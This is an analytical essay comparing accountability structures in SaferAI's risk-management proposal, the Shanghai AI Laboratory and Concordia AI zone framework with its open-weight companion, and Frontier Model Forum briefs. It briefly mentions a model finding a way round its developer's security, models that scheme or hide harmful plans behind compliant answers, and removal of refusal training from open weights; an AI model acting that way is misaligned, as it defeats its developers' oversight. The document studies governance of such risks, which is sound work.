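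"Ultimately accountable" suggests that the head of security could not pass the blame for weak filters to a deputy. But Campos and colleagues specify no consequence for failure and give the risk owner no stated powers, such as a budget or a right to refuse a launch. The committee could therefore approve a release that the head of security opposed, and she would still be accountable for cyber misuse. A developer adopting the proposal would have to decide whether she is accountable only for the filters or also for the results of releases approved over her objection.

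### Why the risk officer may not own a risk

Campos and colleagues argue that the people who advise on a risk decision must not be the people who make it. They therefore propose a senior executive, often called the chief risk officer, who is accountable for the risk management process but owns none of the risks. This officer is responsible for whether the company assesses its risks properly and whether anyone questions the conclusions of the risk owners, who are each responsible for the state of a particular risk.

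Suppose the company made its chief risk officer the owner of cyber misuse risk as well. She would choose the filters and then lead the team that judges whether they are good enough, so any serious criticism would be of her own work. She would face the same pressure to meet the launch date as every other manager with something to deliver. Her oversight of other risks would probably suffer too, because she would be competing for staff and money with the owner of biological risks, whose work she is supposed to review impartially.

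In many industries a central risk function, usually called enterprise risk management, supports the risk officer. Campos and colleagues do not say how large this team should be or what expertise it needs. Expertise matters for a frontier developer because a team without anyone who understands how testers get past filters could check that the tests took place but could hardly challenge them.

The proposal also leaves out who the officer reports to. As a senior executive, the officer would presumably report to the chief executive, who may be the person most eager to launch. The officer can reach the directors indirectly through the central function's work on board papers, but has no right to speak to them alone and no protection against dismissal.

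It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a company keeps these roles separate. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, turned the proposal into criteria and scored twelve companies' policies against them. Only Anthropic had a dedicated executive of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Officer, and Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the role was decision-making or advisory. The officer's duties included approving relevant training and deployment decisions. On a strict reading of Campos and colleagues, someone who approves a launch cannot also be the independent adviser on it, so the company would need a second person to question the approval.

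### Culture, and how bad news travels

A risk officer can only challenge risks she hears about, and Campos and colleagues point out that people several levels below senior management create much of the risk and often notice it first. Their third category, culture, is about those people. It has no single role or reporting line, but Campos and colleagues hold top managers responsible for its "tone", meaning the values that leaders express when they communicate about risk and safety.

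The proposal relies on a speak-up culture to keep managers from filtering out bad news on its way up. In such a culture, staff can raise concerns without fear of the consequences. Aviation has a version called "just culture", which rules out retaliation for reporting problems. Campos and colleagues think a speak-up culture is especially important at AI developers because staff may discover new risks by accident. For example, a tester measuring how quickly a model writes code might notice that it has found a way round the company's own security.

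A key feature of such a culture is a process for reporting problems anonymously. Campos and colleagues do not specify who receives the reports, who investigates them or what happens if they concern the chief executive. Annex B of ISO/IEC 42001 gives more detailed advice on such reporting. An obvious solution would be to send some reports to the internal auditors, who have access to the board, but the proposal does not link the reporting process to internal audit.

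### The board and the auditors who report to it

Campos and colleagues call the board of directors the only body that oversees senior management's decisions. They say its task includes thinking about the longer term, and argue that without a board, senior managers can concentrate too much on short-term performance and ignore risks. The board usually works through an audit committee or a risk committee. They add that a separate governing body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, can do a similar job.

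The fifth category is audit, which can be internal or external. Auditors test whether the risk management framework and the safeguards work and are sufficient. Internal auditors may investigate any process in the organisation and report to the board's audit committee. Campos and colleagues say this arrangement is meant to avoid conflicts of interest with the business.

The auditors can report to a board committee without reporting to anyone they examine. If they reported to the head of security, she could suppress a finding that her staff had tested the filters too gently. If they reported to the chief executive, he would control the budget of the people examining how he approved the launch. The chief risk officer would also have a conflict of interest, because the auditors have to examine whether her team challenged the tests at all.

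That is true only if the committee's members are not executives, and Campos and colleagues do not call for independent directors. At a start-up whose founders fill the board, an audit report would go to the people it assesses, even if the company followed the proposed reporting line exactly.

The paper's executive summary could also mislead a developer about how audit differs from advice. It lists only the risk owner, board oversight and audit as elements of governance, leaving out the chief risk officer, and it gives auditors the job of challenging decisions. In the body of the paper, the risk officer and the central function are mainly responsible for challenging decisions, while auditors regularly check whether the system works. A company that worked from the summary might set up an audit department but not appoint a risk officer. Its auditors could then discover months later that tests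 had been poor, but nobody would have been responsible for objecting when the tests were run.

Internal auditors may also lack technical knowledge, so Campos and colleagues expect companies to use outside auditors too. US listed companies must already hire an outside auditor for their financial statements. In AI, they note, outsiders already carry out capability tests and red-teaming. But these tests examine the model, and a company could pass them all even if its risk owners neglected their duties. Stelling and colleagues also distinguish auditors who verify that a company followed its policy from auditors who assess whether its controls are effective. SaferAI's proposal asks for the second kind of audit, which is harder and needs people who can evaluate technical controls such as filters as well as documents.

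Much of the practical design remained open. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) addresses some of the open questions, including where to find auditors and how far their work should extend across individual models, the systems built around them and the company's governance.

### What outsiders learn

Transparency is the only category that looks outwards. Without it, Campos and colleagues argue, the public and regulators could not judge whether a company manages its risks adequately. They want a developer to disclose three kinds of information:

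- the risks it faces, including the risks its products pose to society;
- its governance structure;
- incidents.

The first two extend what listed companies already publish in their annual reports. In an ordinary annual report, a company warns investors about threats to its profits, so a model that helps criminals break into hospitals might appear only as a legal liability. Campos and colleagues would have the developer also report the harm the hospitals could suffer.

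SaferAI calls incident reports "vital" because AI risks change quickly and errors can stay hidden. The reports can go to regulators or to an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum, however, answers to its member firms and cannot order a model off the market. A report to the Forum could help other developers avoid the same mistake, but it would do little to help the public judge the company unless someone also published it.

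### The risk register

Campos and colleagues connect these roles to the risks themselves through a risk register, a document that the company continuously updates and that all employees can use to see the status of each risk. SaferAI contrasts the register with the risk management policy, which should rarely change.

The register relies on two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurable sign of how high a risk is, such as a model's score on a dangerous task. A key control indicator (KCI) is a measurable sign of how well the safeguards work. For each risk, Campos and colleagues suggest recording:

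- the risk owner;
- the level of risk from the company's riskiest model, before and after safeguards;
- the KRIs;
- the safeguards, their KCIs and how far they reduce the risk;
- which KCI levels the company must reach at which KRI levels, and the risk that would then remain;
- an action plan with deadlines, responsibilities and resources.

The register's entry for cyber misuse would name the head of security and list the test scores, the performance of the filters and the date by which she had promised to improve them. The chief risk officer could see at once that a deadline had passed, and a tester who knew that the filters performed worse than recorded could spot the discrepancy. The register is therefore a modest safeguard against bad news being held back.

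Developers "should" maintain a register, but the six entries are only suggestions for what it "could" contain. Recording a named owner for each risk is therefore optional, even though the executive summary lists named owners as one of the three elements of governance and the register is the only document that would show whether each risk has an owner.

### The rule that puts development on hold

The proposal's firmest constraint on managers is in its section on risk analysis rather than the one on governance. A developer first sets a risk tolerance, the level of risk it commits not to exceed. Campos and colleagues give the example of a chance of no more than 10% per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The developer then translates the tolerance into pairs of thresholds. If a model reaches a key risk indicator (KRI) threshold, the safeguards must reach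 the matching key control indicator (KCI) threshold. If they cannot, development "must" stop until they do.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose the company tolerates a 1% chance per year that criminals use its model in a major attack. Its risk model is a chain of four steps, in which each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

- a capable group tries to use the model in a given year (50%);
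- the group gets past the filters (unknown);
- the model finds a flaw that the group can exploit (40%, at the test score the model has just reached);
- the attack does major damage (25%).

Without filters, the yearly risk is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 5%. To bring it down to 1%, the filters can let through only one group in five, so the KCI threshold is a success rate of 80%. If tests show that the filters stop only 60% of such groups, the yearly risk is 2%, twice the tolerance, and the company has to stop.

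Once the developer has fixed any two of the three quantities (the tolerance, the KRI threshold and the KCI threshold), the third follows. For the gravest risks, Campos and colleagues think it is more realistic to hold the safeguards fixed and adjust capability than to do the reverse, because few safeguards against those risks exist. For such risks, the rule in practice limits how capable a model may be. If its filters remained at 60%, the company in the example could stay within its tolerance only with a model that found usable flaws 20% of the time instead of 40%.

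The rule limits management's discretion mainly through timing. Campos and colleagues want developers to do most of this work in the planning phase, before the final training run. Developers can use scaling laws, which predict a model's performance from its size and computing power, to anticipate the thresholds it will probably cross. They should start early because some safeguards, such as strong protection against theft of the model, take a long time to build, and because release deadlines create pressure to compromise. While no launch is at stake, managers decide how good the filters must be. Two weeks before a launch, they only have to check whether the filters have reached 80%. Even if the chief executive is convinced that 60% is fine, the rule still requires 80%.

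The rule also applies before the usual pre-release review, because some harms, such as a loss of control over a model, could occur during training, as Campos and colleagues note. The proposal is vaguer about what happens after release. Developers must keep monitoring both kinds of indicator and ensure the thresholds are still met, but no equivalent rule requires them to withdraw a model if it stops meeting the thresholds.

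### Where managers keep their discretion

The hold depends on numbers that a company can change in several ways, most simply by raising its risk tolerance. Campos and colleagues believe that regulators should set the tolerance, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does by allowing less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Where no regulator does, developers set their own. They should consult the public, and they must justify and document any significant departure from other industries' norms. But the proposal does not specify who within the company sets the tolerance or may later revise it. If senior managers can double it in the week before launch, the example company's filters pass at 60%. Requiring the board to approve any change would be a natural safeguard, and its omission is odd given the board's large role elsewhere in the proposal.

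Changing the estimates is less conspicuous. Suppose someone argues that the probability of a capable group trying to use the model is 25% per year, not 50%. The estimated risk with the existing filters falls from 2% to 1%, and the hold no longer applies, even though the tolerance, the model and the filters are unchanged. The new estimate might be right. Campos and colleagues suggest deriving such figures from structured expert surveys and measurements, but they concede that current methods cannot rigorously show that a given KCI threshold keeps risk within the tolerance, which would leave a determined manager plenty of room to argue.

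The proposal sets stricter requirements for capability tests than for the risk models that turn test scores into probabilities of harm. Tests must aim for an upper bound on what the AI model can do and match the efforts of real attackers. Independent third parties should vet the test protocols and have the permission and resources to run their own tests. For the risk models, Campos and colleagues ask only for good documentation, which the company should share with "relevant stakeholders".

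SaferAI also acknowledges that its framework lacks thresholds for combinations of capability and deployment conditions. A fully adequate framework would set them, because risk also depends on how many copies of a model are running and under what conditions. SaferAI postponed these thresholds to keep the proposal readable and close to what developers already do. Without them, a developer could release a model to 50 vetted security firms and later open it to everyone, and the model's capability score would be the same both times.

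### Who prevails in a dispute

Suppose the chief risk officer objects to the new 25% estimate, the head of security defends it, and the senior committee wants to launch. The committee decides, and the proposal does not require it to answer the objection or wait. The officer's team prepares information for the board, but Campos and colleagues set no schedule for this and do not require that directors hear of a disagreement before the launch. The auditors could investigate the estimate, but their report might well arrive months later.

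Even if the directors hear of the dispute in time, their powers are unclear. Campos and colleagues write that the board provides "checks and balances" and explain this largely by analogy with listed companies. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires US listed companies to have an audit committee, and financial firms often have a risk committee too. The analogy shows that such committees are normal, but not whether directors must approve a dangerous training run, can delay a launch or may overturn a decision to lift a hold. A board can usually replace a chief executive, but that is a drastic way to settle a disagreement over one probability estimate. A committee formed to oversee a company's accounts may also have no member able to judge the estimate.

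The omission is a little surprising, because the paper's glossary includes "decision rights" in its definition of risk governance. Stelling and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the proposal, later criticised companies' policies because it was "not clear who has final decision or veto rights". The criticism is fair, but it would also apply to a company that followed the 2025 proposal exactly.

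There is a reasonable case for denying the risk officer a veto, since it would make her part of the decision. But this does not explain why she has no right to take a dispute to the board. If a launch had to wait until the directors had heard her objection, she would still be an adviser and others would still decide. The hold rule already stops a launch when everyone accepts the 80% threshold and the filters reach only 60%, so no veto is needed in that case. A board hearing would help most when the threshold itself is in dispute, because the hold rule helps least there and the proposal leaves the decision to the managers who want to launch.

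## Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI: internal governance, risk zones and open-weight release

SaferAI's hold rule requires developers to stop development when a safeguard falls short of a numerical threshold they set in advance. The framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI is looser. It sorts models into green, yellow and red zones, and a model's zone determines which safeguards and internal procedures it needs. How well this works depends largely on who assigns the zone and who has to act on it.

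The current version, Framework 2.0, dates from July 2026. Tse and colleagues summarise parts of it in their November 2026 companion for open-weight models. They describe the risk zones at some length but cover the internal governance section in one sentence, which lists the internal bodies involved without explaining how they work.

### From version 1.0 to version 2.0

The laboratory and Concordia AI released version 1.0 of their framework at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter about the conference, described it as a guideline for developers of general-purpose models. A year earlier the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, had presented a "45-degree law", under which AI safety should advance in proportion to capability. Zhou also suggested yellow lines as warnings and red lines as limits. The framework turned these ideas into a procedure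 for companies.

Both versions of the framework have the same six stages: risk identification, thresholds, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance, so governance has been included from the start. F1.5, released in February 2026, updated the test results but not the rules. The laboratory's project page, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, describes it as an incremental update covering more recent models and benchmarks.

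The clearest change in version 2.0 is in the list of risks that have red and yellow lines. Version 1.0 covered seven areas:

- cyber offence;
- biological and chemical risks;
- persuasion and manipulation;
- AI research and development that runs outside human control;
- strategic deception and scheming;
- self-replication;
- collusion between AI systems.

According to Tse and colleagues, the red lines in version 2.0 concern cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks, large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Uncontrolled research, deception and self-replication probably now come under loss of control. Collusion is not on the list. With this regrouping, one manager in a company might now be responsible for a risk that three people used to share.

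The companion adapts version 2.0 to open weights but does not compare it with version 1.0, so it does not show whether the internal committees or their powers changed between versions.

### Committees, review boards and accountability lines

The governance stage is meant to ensure that a developer carries out the whole risk process rigorously, keeps monitoring it and adapts it as threats and capabilities change. According to Tse and colleagues, the internal governance section of Framework 2.0 focuses on "risk committees, review boards, and internal accountability lines".

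In the company whose model was good at exploiting software flaws, a review board might examine the test results and a risk committee might decide whether the filters were good enough. The head of security would have an accountability line to whoever answers for her work. This division of labour is a guess, because the companion does not explain how a risk committee differs from a review board. It also leaves out who sits on either body, whether members may come from the product team, and whether either body can block a launch. If the laboratory and Concordia AI settled these points, they did so in the governance section of Framework 2.0 itself.

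A review board's ability to challenge decisions independently depends most on who its members are. Outside experts and senior staff from other departments could seriously question the head of security's tests, but a board of managers who want to launch the model would add little scrutiny.

A "review board" is also presumably an internal panel, not the company's board of directors. Tse and colleagues do not mention directors in their account of governance, so it gives no indication of what directors should hear, how often, or after which events. Accountability lines might reach the directors or end with the chief executive. The summary also includes no role as specific as SaferAI's risk owner, although an accountability line could well start with one.

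In the companion, Tse and colleagues recommend internal audits to monitor failures, declining performance and unsafe behaviour, citing industry guidance. They also recommend giving outside auditors full access to an open-weight model, including its weights and internal states, before its release. Both kinds of audit mainly examine the model, so they would not necessarily reveal that a risk committee had skipped a meeting or approved a launch without reading the test results.

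In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argued that internal audit could give directors a more accurate picture of a developer's risks and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers, but warned that senior management can capture the auditors. The paper is about frontier developers in general and is not evidence of what Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI require. Machine-written summaries sometimes cite it when they credit the Shanghai framework with an internal audit function that reports to the board.

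The companion is more specific about transparency. Tse and colleagues want developers to disclose three things in the model card, the document that describes a model to outsiders:

- whether the model uses extended internal reasoning;
- whether safety monitoring covers the full reasoning or only the final answer;
- what risk the monitoring leaves unaddressed.

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI are concerned that a model could form a harmful plan in its reasoning while its answers look compliant. These disclosures would help an outside researcher judge the model, but they would not show who approved its release or whether somebody objected. SaferAI's request that developers publish their governance structure is aimed more at that kind of information.

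For emergencies, Tse and colleagues cite other people's recommendations that developers prepare response plans, set up open-source governance committees and assess security risks before release. The passage does not cover who would declare an emergency or what that person could order.

### How a model gets its zone

A red line marks an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line gives early warning that such an outcome is becoming possible. Version 1.0 bases these lines on a combination of the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability. For the example company, the deployment environment includes who has access to the model and what oversight exists, the threat source is a criminal group, and the enabling capability is the model's skill at exploiting software flaws.

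Unlike SaferAI's thresholds, this method takes deployment conditions into account, so the company would have a reason to reconsider the zone if it opened the model to everyone after a trial with vetted firms. The drawback is that the classification depends on a description of the deployment, which product managers are best placed to write.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the laboratory's technical report, explains what each zone meant under version 1.0. A green-zone model is suitable for routine deployment with continuous monitoring. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. For a red-zone model, the developer suspends development, deployment or both until it has adequately reduced the risk.

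The companion adds that a yellow-zone model requires "enhanced safeguards and authorization", whereas a green-zone model is safe to deploy with standard measures. Tse and colleagues also write that the zone directly determines which governance protocols apply. This matters for decision rights because a product manager could perhaps launch a green-zone model routinely, while a yellow-zone model needs someone's explicit consent. The technical report does not mention authorisation when it describes the zones, but this is weak evidence that the requirement is new in version 2.0, since the description is short and may have left it out.

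The companion does not specify who must authorise a yellow-zone model. If it were the risk committee, moving from green to yellow would take the decision away from the people with a launch date to meet. If it were the head of the product, the same manager would decide in both zones, and the yellow zone would add only a required signature.

Under version 1.0, a developer whose model is in the red zone suspends "development and/or deployment", so it could cancel the launch but keep training the model or using it internally. That would do little about risks that arise before release. The companion's general description refers to "restrictions" on development and deployment, which might fall short of the halt that SaferAI requires.

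The companion and the technical report's account of the zones both describe what happens to a red-zone model, but neither specifies which person or role has the authority to stop a model or lift a suspension. Someone has to judge whether the company has reduced the risk enough, and if that person also wanted to launch the model, they may lift the suspension too soon.

### What the first classifications showed

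The laboratory tested 18 models for the July 2025 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. None crossed a red line, so the results provide no evidence of how a suspension would work. No model crossed the yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and some reasoning models were in it for self-replication or for deception and scheming.

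Those models are now old. In August 2026, Concordia AI reported that several models had crossed a key threshold on its risk monitoring platform and that its risk indices had risen severalfold. This suggests that fewer models would be well within the green zone today, but the platform is a separate project, so its results do not place any model in a particular zone.

If most frontier models are in the yellow zone in at least one area, most releases need authorisation, so who gives it matters more. Approval could also become a formality. A committee that has approved ten models that were yellow for persuasiveness may not look closely at an eleventh that is yellow for cyber offence.

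For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory could not rule out that most of the models belonged in the yellow zone, and said that any stronger claim would need detailed threat modelling and further assessment. A company with such inconclusive results has to treat the model either as yellow until tests show otherwise or as green until tests show a danger. Under the second policy, a developer that tested less would face fewer restrictions. The zones work well only if someone without a stake in the launch decides how to treat inconclusive results.

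Chinese law also requires approval from outside the company. Providers of generative AI models that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must register them with regulators and pass a security assessment before deployment, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). To pass, a provider must show, among other things, that its model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination and respects individual rights. These criteria overlap little with the red lines. A model could pass the assessment and still be in the yellow zone for cyber offence, so the assessment does not replace the company's own authorisation.

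### What changes when the developer publishes the weights

Many measures in Framework 2.0 assume that a developer can restrict who uses a model, monitor how they use it and withdraw it if something goes wrong. Tse and colleagues searched the six stages for measures that depend on this control. The yellow zone is the most affected. Its safeguards are identity checks on users, limits on inputs and outputs that pass through the developer's servers, and oversight of where and how customers deploy the model. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own machines and avoid all three.

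The companion therefore keeps the three zones and changes what a developer does in each of them.

| Zone | Developer keeps control of the model | Developer plans to publish the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Routine deployment with continuous monitoring | Full release, with documentation and monitoring through whatever feedback channels exist |
| Yellow | Stronger safeguards, controlled deployment and authorisation | Staged or restricted release, or access through the developer's servers while it evaluates publishing the weights |
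| Red | Suspension or restriction of development, deployment or both | Suspension or postponement of release until a re-evaluation |

Qualifying as green is also harder for an open-weight model, because the remaining risk has to be acceptable both for the published model and for the versions others might make from it, including versions with the safeguards deliberately removed.

If the example company planned to publish its weights, the head of security's filters would lose most of their value. Tse and colleagues note that anyone with the weights can trivially disable such filters, though the filters still prevent accidents and deter unsophisticated users. The model's training to refuse harmful requests stays with the weights, but a small number of harmful training examples can undo it. Techniques to make a model forget dangerous knowledge have also failed, in some cases after further training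 on as few as ten unrelated examples. The head of security would still be the risk owner for cyber misuse, but she would have very few ways to manage it after release.

The companion accordingly sets a stricter capability test for open-weight developers, who have to assess what a well-resourced group could get out of the model through further training. A developer that keeps control of its model can assess it as customers will meet it, with refusals and monitoring in place. Tse and colleagues also want lower thresholds for open-weight models, because a single release reaches ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced groups all at once. A professional team could strip out the safeguards and publish the result, which ordinary users could then download without any skill. The companion does not specify how much lower the thresholds should be.

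It adds a fourth consideration, societal resilience, meaning how well a society can withstand and recover from harm caused by AI. A model crosses the threshold when the risk from its capability, likely users and deployment exceeds what society can absorb. Whether a model is acceptable could therefore change from year to year, for example with how well hospitals are defended against hackers. Publishing a model's weights may improve resilience, because defenders can adapt the model and run it themselves.

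Resilience is sensible to consider but difficult to govern. Tse and colleagues recommend judging the four considerations together instead of testing each separately, so a manager who wants to launch can offset a worrying capability score with optimism about the world's cyber defences. It is also unclear whose resilience counts, because the companion refers to "the receiving society", but people anywhere can download the weights, including in countries whose hospitals have hardly any defences. SaferAI's paired thresholds have their own weaknesses, but they at least require a manager to change a number to justify the same launch.

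The companion applies only to open-weight models with capabilities close to the frontier and analyzes only misuse and accidents. Tse and colleagues leave out loss of control and systemic risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes either worse. But they keep the red line for loss of control, so a model that crossed it would still have its release suspended.

### The decision before release

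Nobody can recall published weights, so the developer has to do much of the risk management before release that it could otherwise do afterwards. Tse and colleagues recommend simulating the attacks that others might carry out on the model, such as further training for malicious purposes or direct edits to the weights, and call this a necessary step for open-weight release. Ordinary tests, in which testers send requests and read the answers, give only a lower bound on the harm that a determined attacker could cause.

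Some of the most important decisions come even earlier, before training. Removing hazardous material from the training data is among the most durable safeguards, since further training cannot restore a capability the model never learned. It is an incomplete defence because an attacker can still give the model dangerous information when using it. The gap between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them widens as models get larger, so the choice of size also affects the risk. A review board that first met two weeks before launch would be too late to influence either decision. It could refuse the release or ask for a new training run, but both are expensive and retraining could take months.

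The companion bases the scrutiny a model needs on how it compares with the best closed models. A model that surpasses them warrants the most intensive evaluation, a third-party audit and continuous monitoring after release. One that matches them needs standardised evaluation and shared safety guidance, and one well below them needs only lighter measures. The reasoning is that a release adds little risk if it reproduces capabilities that are already cheap and easy to obtain.

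That argument is persuasive when the capabilities are actually available elsewhere. But a closed model may have a dangerous skill that its developer's filters keep from most users, and an open model with the same skill would then add a good deal of risk. Scrutiny of equally dangerous open models would also fall over time as closed models improved. The strictest tier relies partly on monitoring after release, which Tse and colleagues describe as underdeveloped for open weights, so risk control for the most capable models depends almost entirely on the evaluation and the audit.

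Comparing each release with what already exists can hide a gradual rise in risk. Suppose each of ten releases raises the risk by 5% over the one before. A committee that looks only at the latest step sees a small increase each time, but after ten releases the risk is about 1.63 times its starting level (1.05^10). Tse and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend that developers periodically review whether the trend calls for a different threshold. They also recommend repeating the relevant tests after any material change in training data, model design, tool use or release method. They do not name a person who could insist on either measure.

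The developer can choose an option between publishing the weights and withholding the model. It can give the model to selected researchers first, let approved users download it, or offer access through its own servers while it evaluates whether to publish the weights. Server access is safer than approved downloads because the developer can easily withdraw it, whereas an approved user could pass the weights on.

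The companion's main example is GLM-5.3, which Z.AI released in stages in August 2026, citing the risk of misuse. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then opened access more widely, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations and preparations. The example comes from Z.AI's own statement, and Z.AI is one of the companion's two publishers, so it is not an independent assessment. It still shows that an open-weight developer with commercial reasons to hurry can delay publication. It leaves unclear who at Z.AI approved each stage, and whether a bad report from the security partners would have stopped the next stage.

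### Who answers for a modified model

Tse and colleagues write that after release, the developer's committees and accountability lines remain necessary but are "no longer sufficient". They do not cover the people who modify, host or redeploy the model. The companion therefore calls for equivalent internal processes at each of these later stages, adapted to what each party does. A large hosting company could presumably set up a risk committee, but someone who retrains the model at home and publishes the result has no organisation to govern, and the companion offers no substitute for internal governance there.

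Suppose that a month after the example company publishes its weights, researchers find a modified copy that helps criminals break into hospitals. The company moves the model into the red zone. It can warn hospitals, ask hosting platforms to remove the copy and publish a safer version, but it cannot make anyone delete the old one. Tse and colleagues write that the response must then come from the wider ecosystem, and suggest shared systems for early warning and incident response. An open-weight developer would need to agree before release who will contact the platforms and who may speak for the company, because it can do little else to stop the model after release.

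Hosting platforms are the main remaining point of control. They can check who downloads a model and monitor how people use it, and researchers find model cards and evaluation results there. But restrictions on a model's use often disappear when someone uploads a modified version, and a platform cannot control copies that people have already saved. Developers can also look for misuse of similar models on their own servers, or try to trace modified copies through identifying marks in the weights, though a skilled user can remove these marks.

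Legal responsibility for modified models is partly settled in Europe. Under the Code of Practice for the EU's AI Act, as Tse and colleagues describe it, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider if the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A company that retrained the example model to attack hospital systems might well qualify. It is less clear whether a group that only removed the refusals would, because the model already had the capabilities. One could argue that removing refusals significantly raises the systemic risk, or that the original developer should have expected it.

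The companion treats responsibility for harmful modifications as an open question. Its provisions on transparency and outside oversight partly address this by making it easier to discover a dangerous copy and sometimes to trace its origin. But the developer, the person who modified the model and the platform that hosted it could all agree on the facts and still blame one another for the harm.

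## The Frontier Model Forum: accountability as a component of a company's framework

SaferAI proposes a risk officer who owns no risks, and Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI propose risk committees and review boards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, an issue brief from November 2024, instead lets each developer choose its own arrangements and describe them in its safety framework. The brief lists five components of such a framework: risk identification, thresholds, assessment, mitigation and, last, governance.

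The Forum drew the list from its members' published frameworks, expert advice and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. It calls the list a "preliminary consensus among member firms" and accepts that other approaches could also meet the Seoul commitments.

### What a framework should disclose about governance

The governance part of the brief is three paragraphs long and covers six subjects.

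| What the framework would describe | Verb | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments that ensure the company follows its framework | "may" | "to the extent feasible", and if other company documents do not cover them |
| Internal and external oversight mechanisms | "should" | "as appropriate" |
| How the company updates the framework, including any events that trigger an update | "should" | "as appropriate" |
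| Internal processes and special approvals for changing it | "may" | "if appropriate" |
| When the company will publish important changes | "should consider" | none |
| How outsiders helped to develop the framework | "should" | "if applicable" |

None of these is a requirement, and the weakest verb, "may", applies to compliance, where a developer might expect the strongest. In a summary table at the end of the brief, the Forum drops the "may" and tells developers to outline their compliance measures and indicate their "internal accountability and governance frameworks". The main text is probably the better guide to what the Forum meant, since the table only condenses it.

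Neither version specifies any roles. The company whose model proved good at exploiting software flaws could cover internal oversight by writing that a safety committee oversees the framework. Readers would not learn whether the head of security sits on the committee, whether any member is independent of her, or whether the committee can delay the launch.

The brief also leaves out what happens when someone breaks the rules. If a product manager released the model before the required tests were finished, the Forum's advice on compliance would not help the company decide who should investigate, who should be told or whether to withdraw the model.

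A weakness in SaferAI's proposal is that it does not specify who may loosen a limit shortly before a launch. In its advice on updates, the Forum suggests that a framework may describe special approvals for changes, but it does not recommend who should give them.

The brief is narrower on outside involvement than the Seoul commitment behind it, which it quotes in a footnote. Under that commitment, companies explain how outsiders are involved, if at all, in assessing the risks, the adequacy of the framework and the company's adherence to it. The main text covers only how outsiders helped to develop the framework. A company could consult outsiders while drafting and report that, even if no outsider ever checked whether it followed the framework. The line on external oversight mechanisms partly fills this gap, where the company considers them appropriate.

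### The commitment to pause

The brief discusses stopping a model only under mitigation. A company commits to taking "appropriate action such as restricting further development and public deployment" if a model passes a threshold and the company lacks effective safeguards for it, until it has them. The Forum notes that every safety framework at the time contained such a commitment.

This is looser than SaferAI's rule that development must stop. "Such as" allows other responses, and the summary table refers to pausing development "or" deployment to the public. A company could therefore cancel a launch and keep using the model internally, as it could under the Shanghai framework's red zone. Criteria for resuming are optional.

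The brief does not identify who judges whether the safeguards are effective, who orders the pause or who can end it.

### Assessors and decision-makers

The Frontier Model Forum wrote in the brief that future briefs would cover governance mechanisms in more depth. Its fullest account of who does what came five months later, in a technical report, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). A capability assessment is a set of tests, followed by analysis, to find out whether a model has dangerous abilities. The report describes three groups of people:

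- an assessment team, which most developers keep separate from the people building the model;
- methodology reviewers, whom some developers add for certain deployments to check the methods and challenge assumptions;
- designated decision-makers, who act on the results.

The decision-makers typically answer for the outcome and formally accept the residual risk. They have enough authority to decide whether to deploy a model and whether to continue training it. The Forum explains that separating decision-makers from assessors lets technical experts consider safety without direct pressure from the project. Clear accountability also avoids cases where several teams share responsibility and nobody is answerable.

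SaferAI would probably agree with most of this, but the passage describes practices without requiring them. It says developers "may choose" to separate assessors from decision-makers, and it lists powers that decision-makers "typically" have. The Forum presents the whole report as a field-wide view, not any one organisation's method, so a reader cannot assume that a particular member works this way.

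The design also gives nobody the job of challenging what the decision-maker does with the assessment results. Decision-makers are supposed to have "the standing to balance competing organizational priorities", which a chief executive with a launch date to meet would have. Unlike the assessors, he would not be shielded from the project's pressures. The methodology reviewers could question how the company measured the model's hacking skills, but they have no stated part in the decision and no reporting line.

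Some developers also preregister their assessments, writing down the methods, scoring rules and planned analysis before testing starts. If the company had recorded that solving 12 of 20 hacking challenges would count as a warning, nobody could quietly raise the number to 15 after the model solved 13. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that preregistration may sometimes be undesirable, because testers often discover flaws in an experiment only while running it. That seems a better reason to record and explain each change to the plan than to have no plan.

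Two decisions before the final one also matter. The first is whether a model needs a full assessment. Developers may exempt models they expect to stay well below the frontier, and models trained with less than a set amount of computing power unless those models have specialised abilities. Research and assessment teams often together identify which training runs could greatly increase capability, so the people building a model may influence how closely others examine it.

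The second question is how long to wait. A bottleneck assessment, which tests for the skills that attackers are now held back by lacking, takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if the early findings are worrying. The example company has two weeks until launch, so one bad result would use up that time. Some developers add precautionary safeguards and continue the tests during a limited release. This gives managers an alternative to a full launch or a delay, but the release starts before the evidence is complete.

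### Who sets the thresholds

Each developer sets the thresholds it uses to judge its own results. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey of members' practice, describes two kinds, applied in sequence. A model crosses the first when it has a capability that could enable extreme harm without safeguards. The second limits how much risk can remain with safeguards in place for release or further training to be acceptable. The example model has crossed the first threshold, and the dispute over its filters is about the second.

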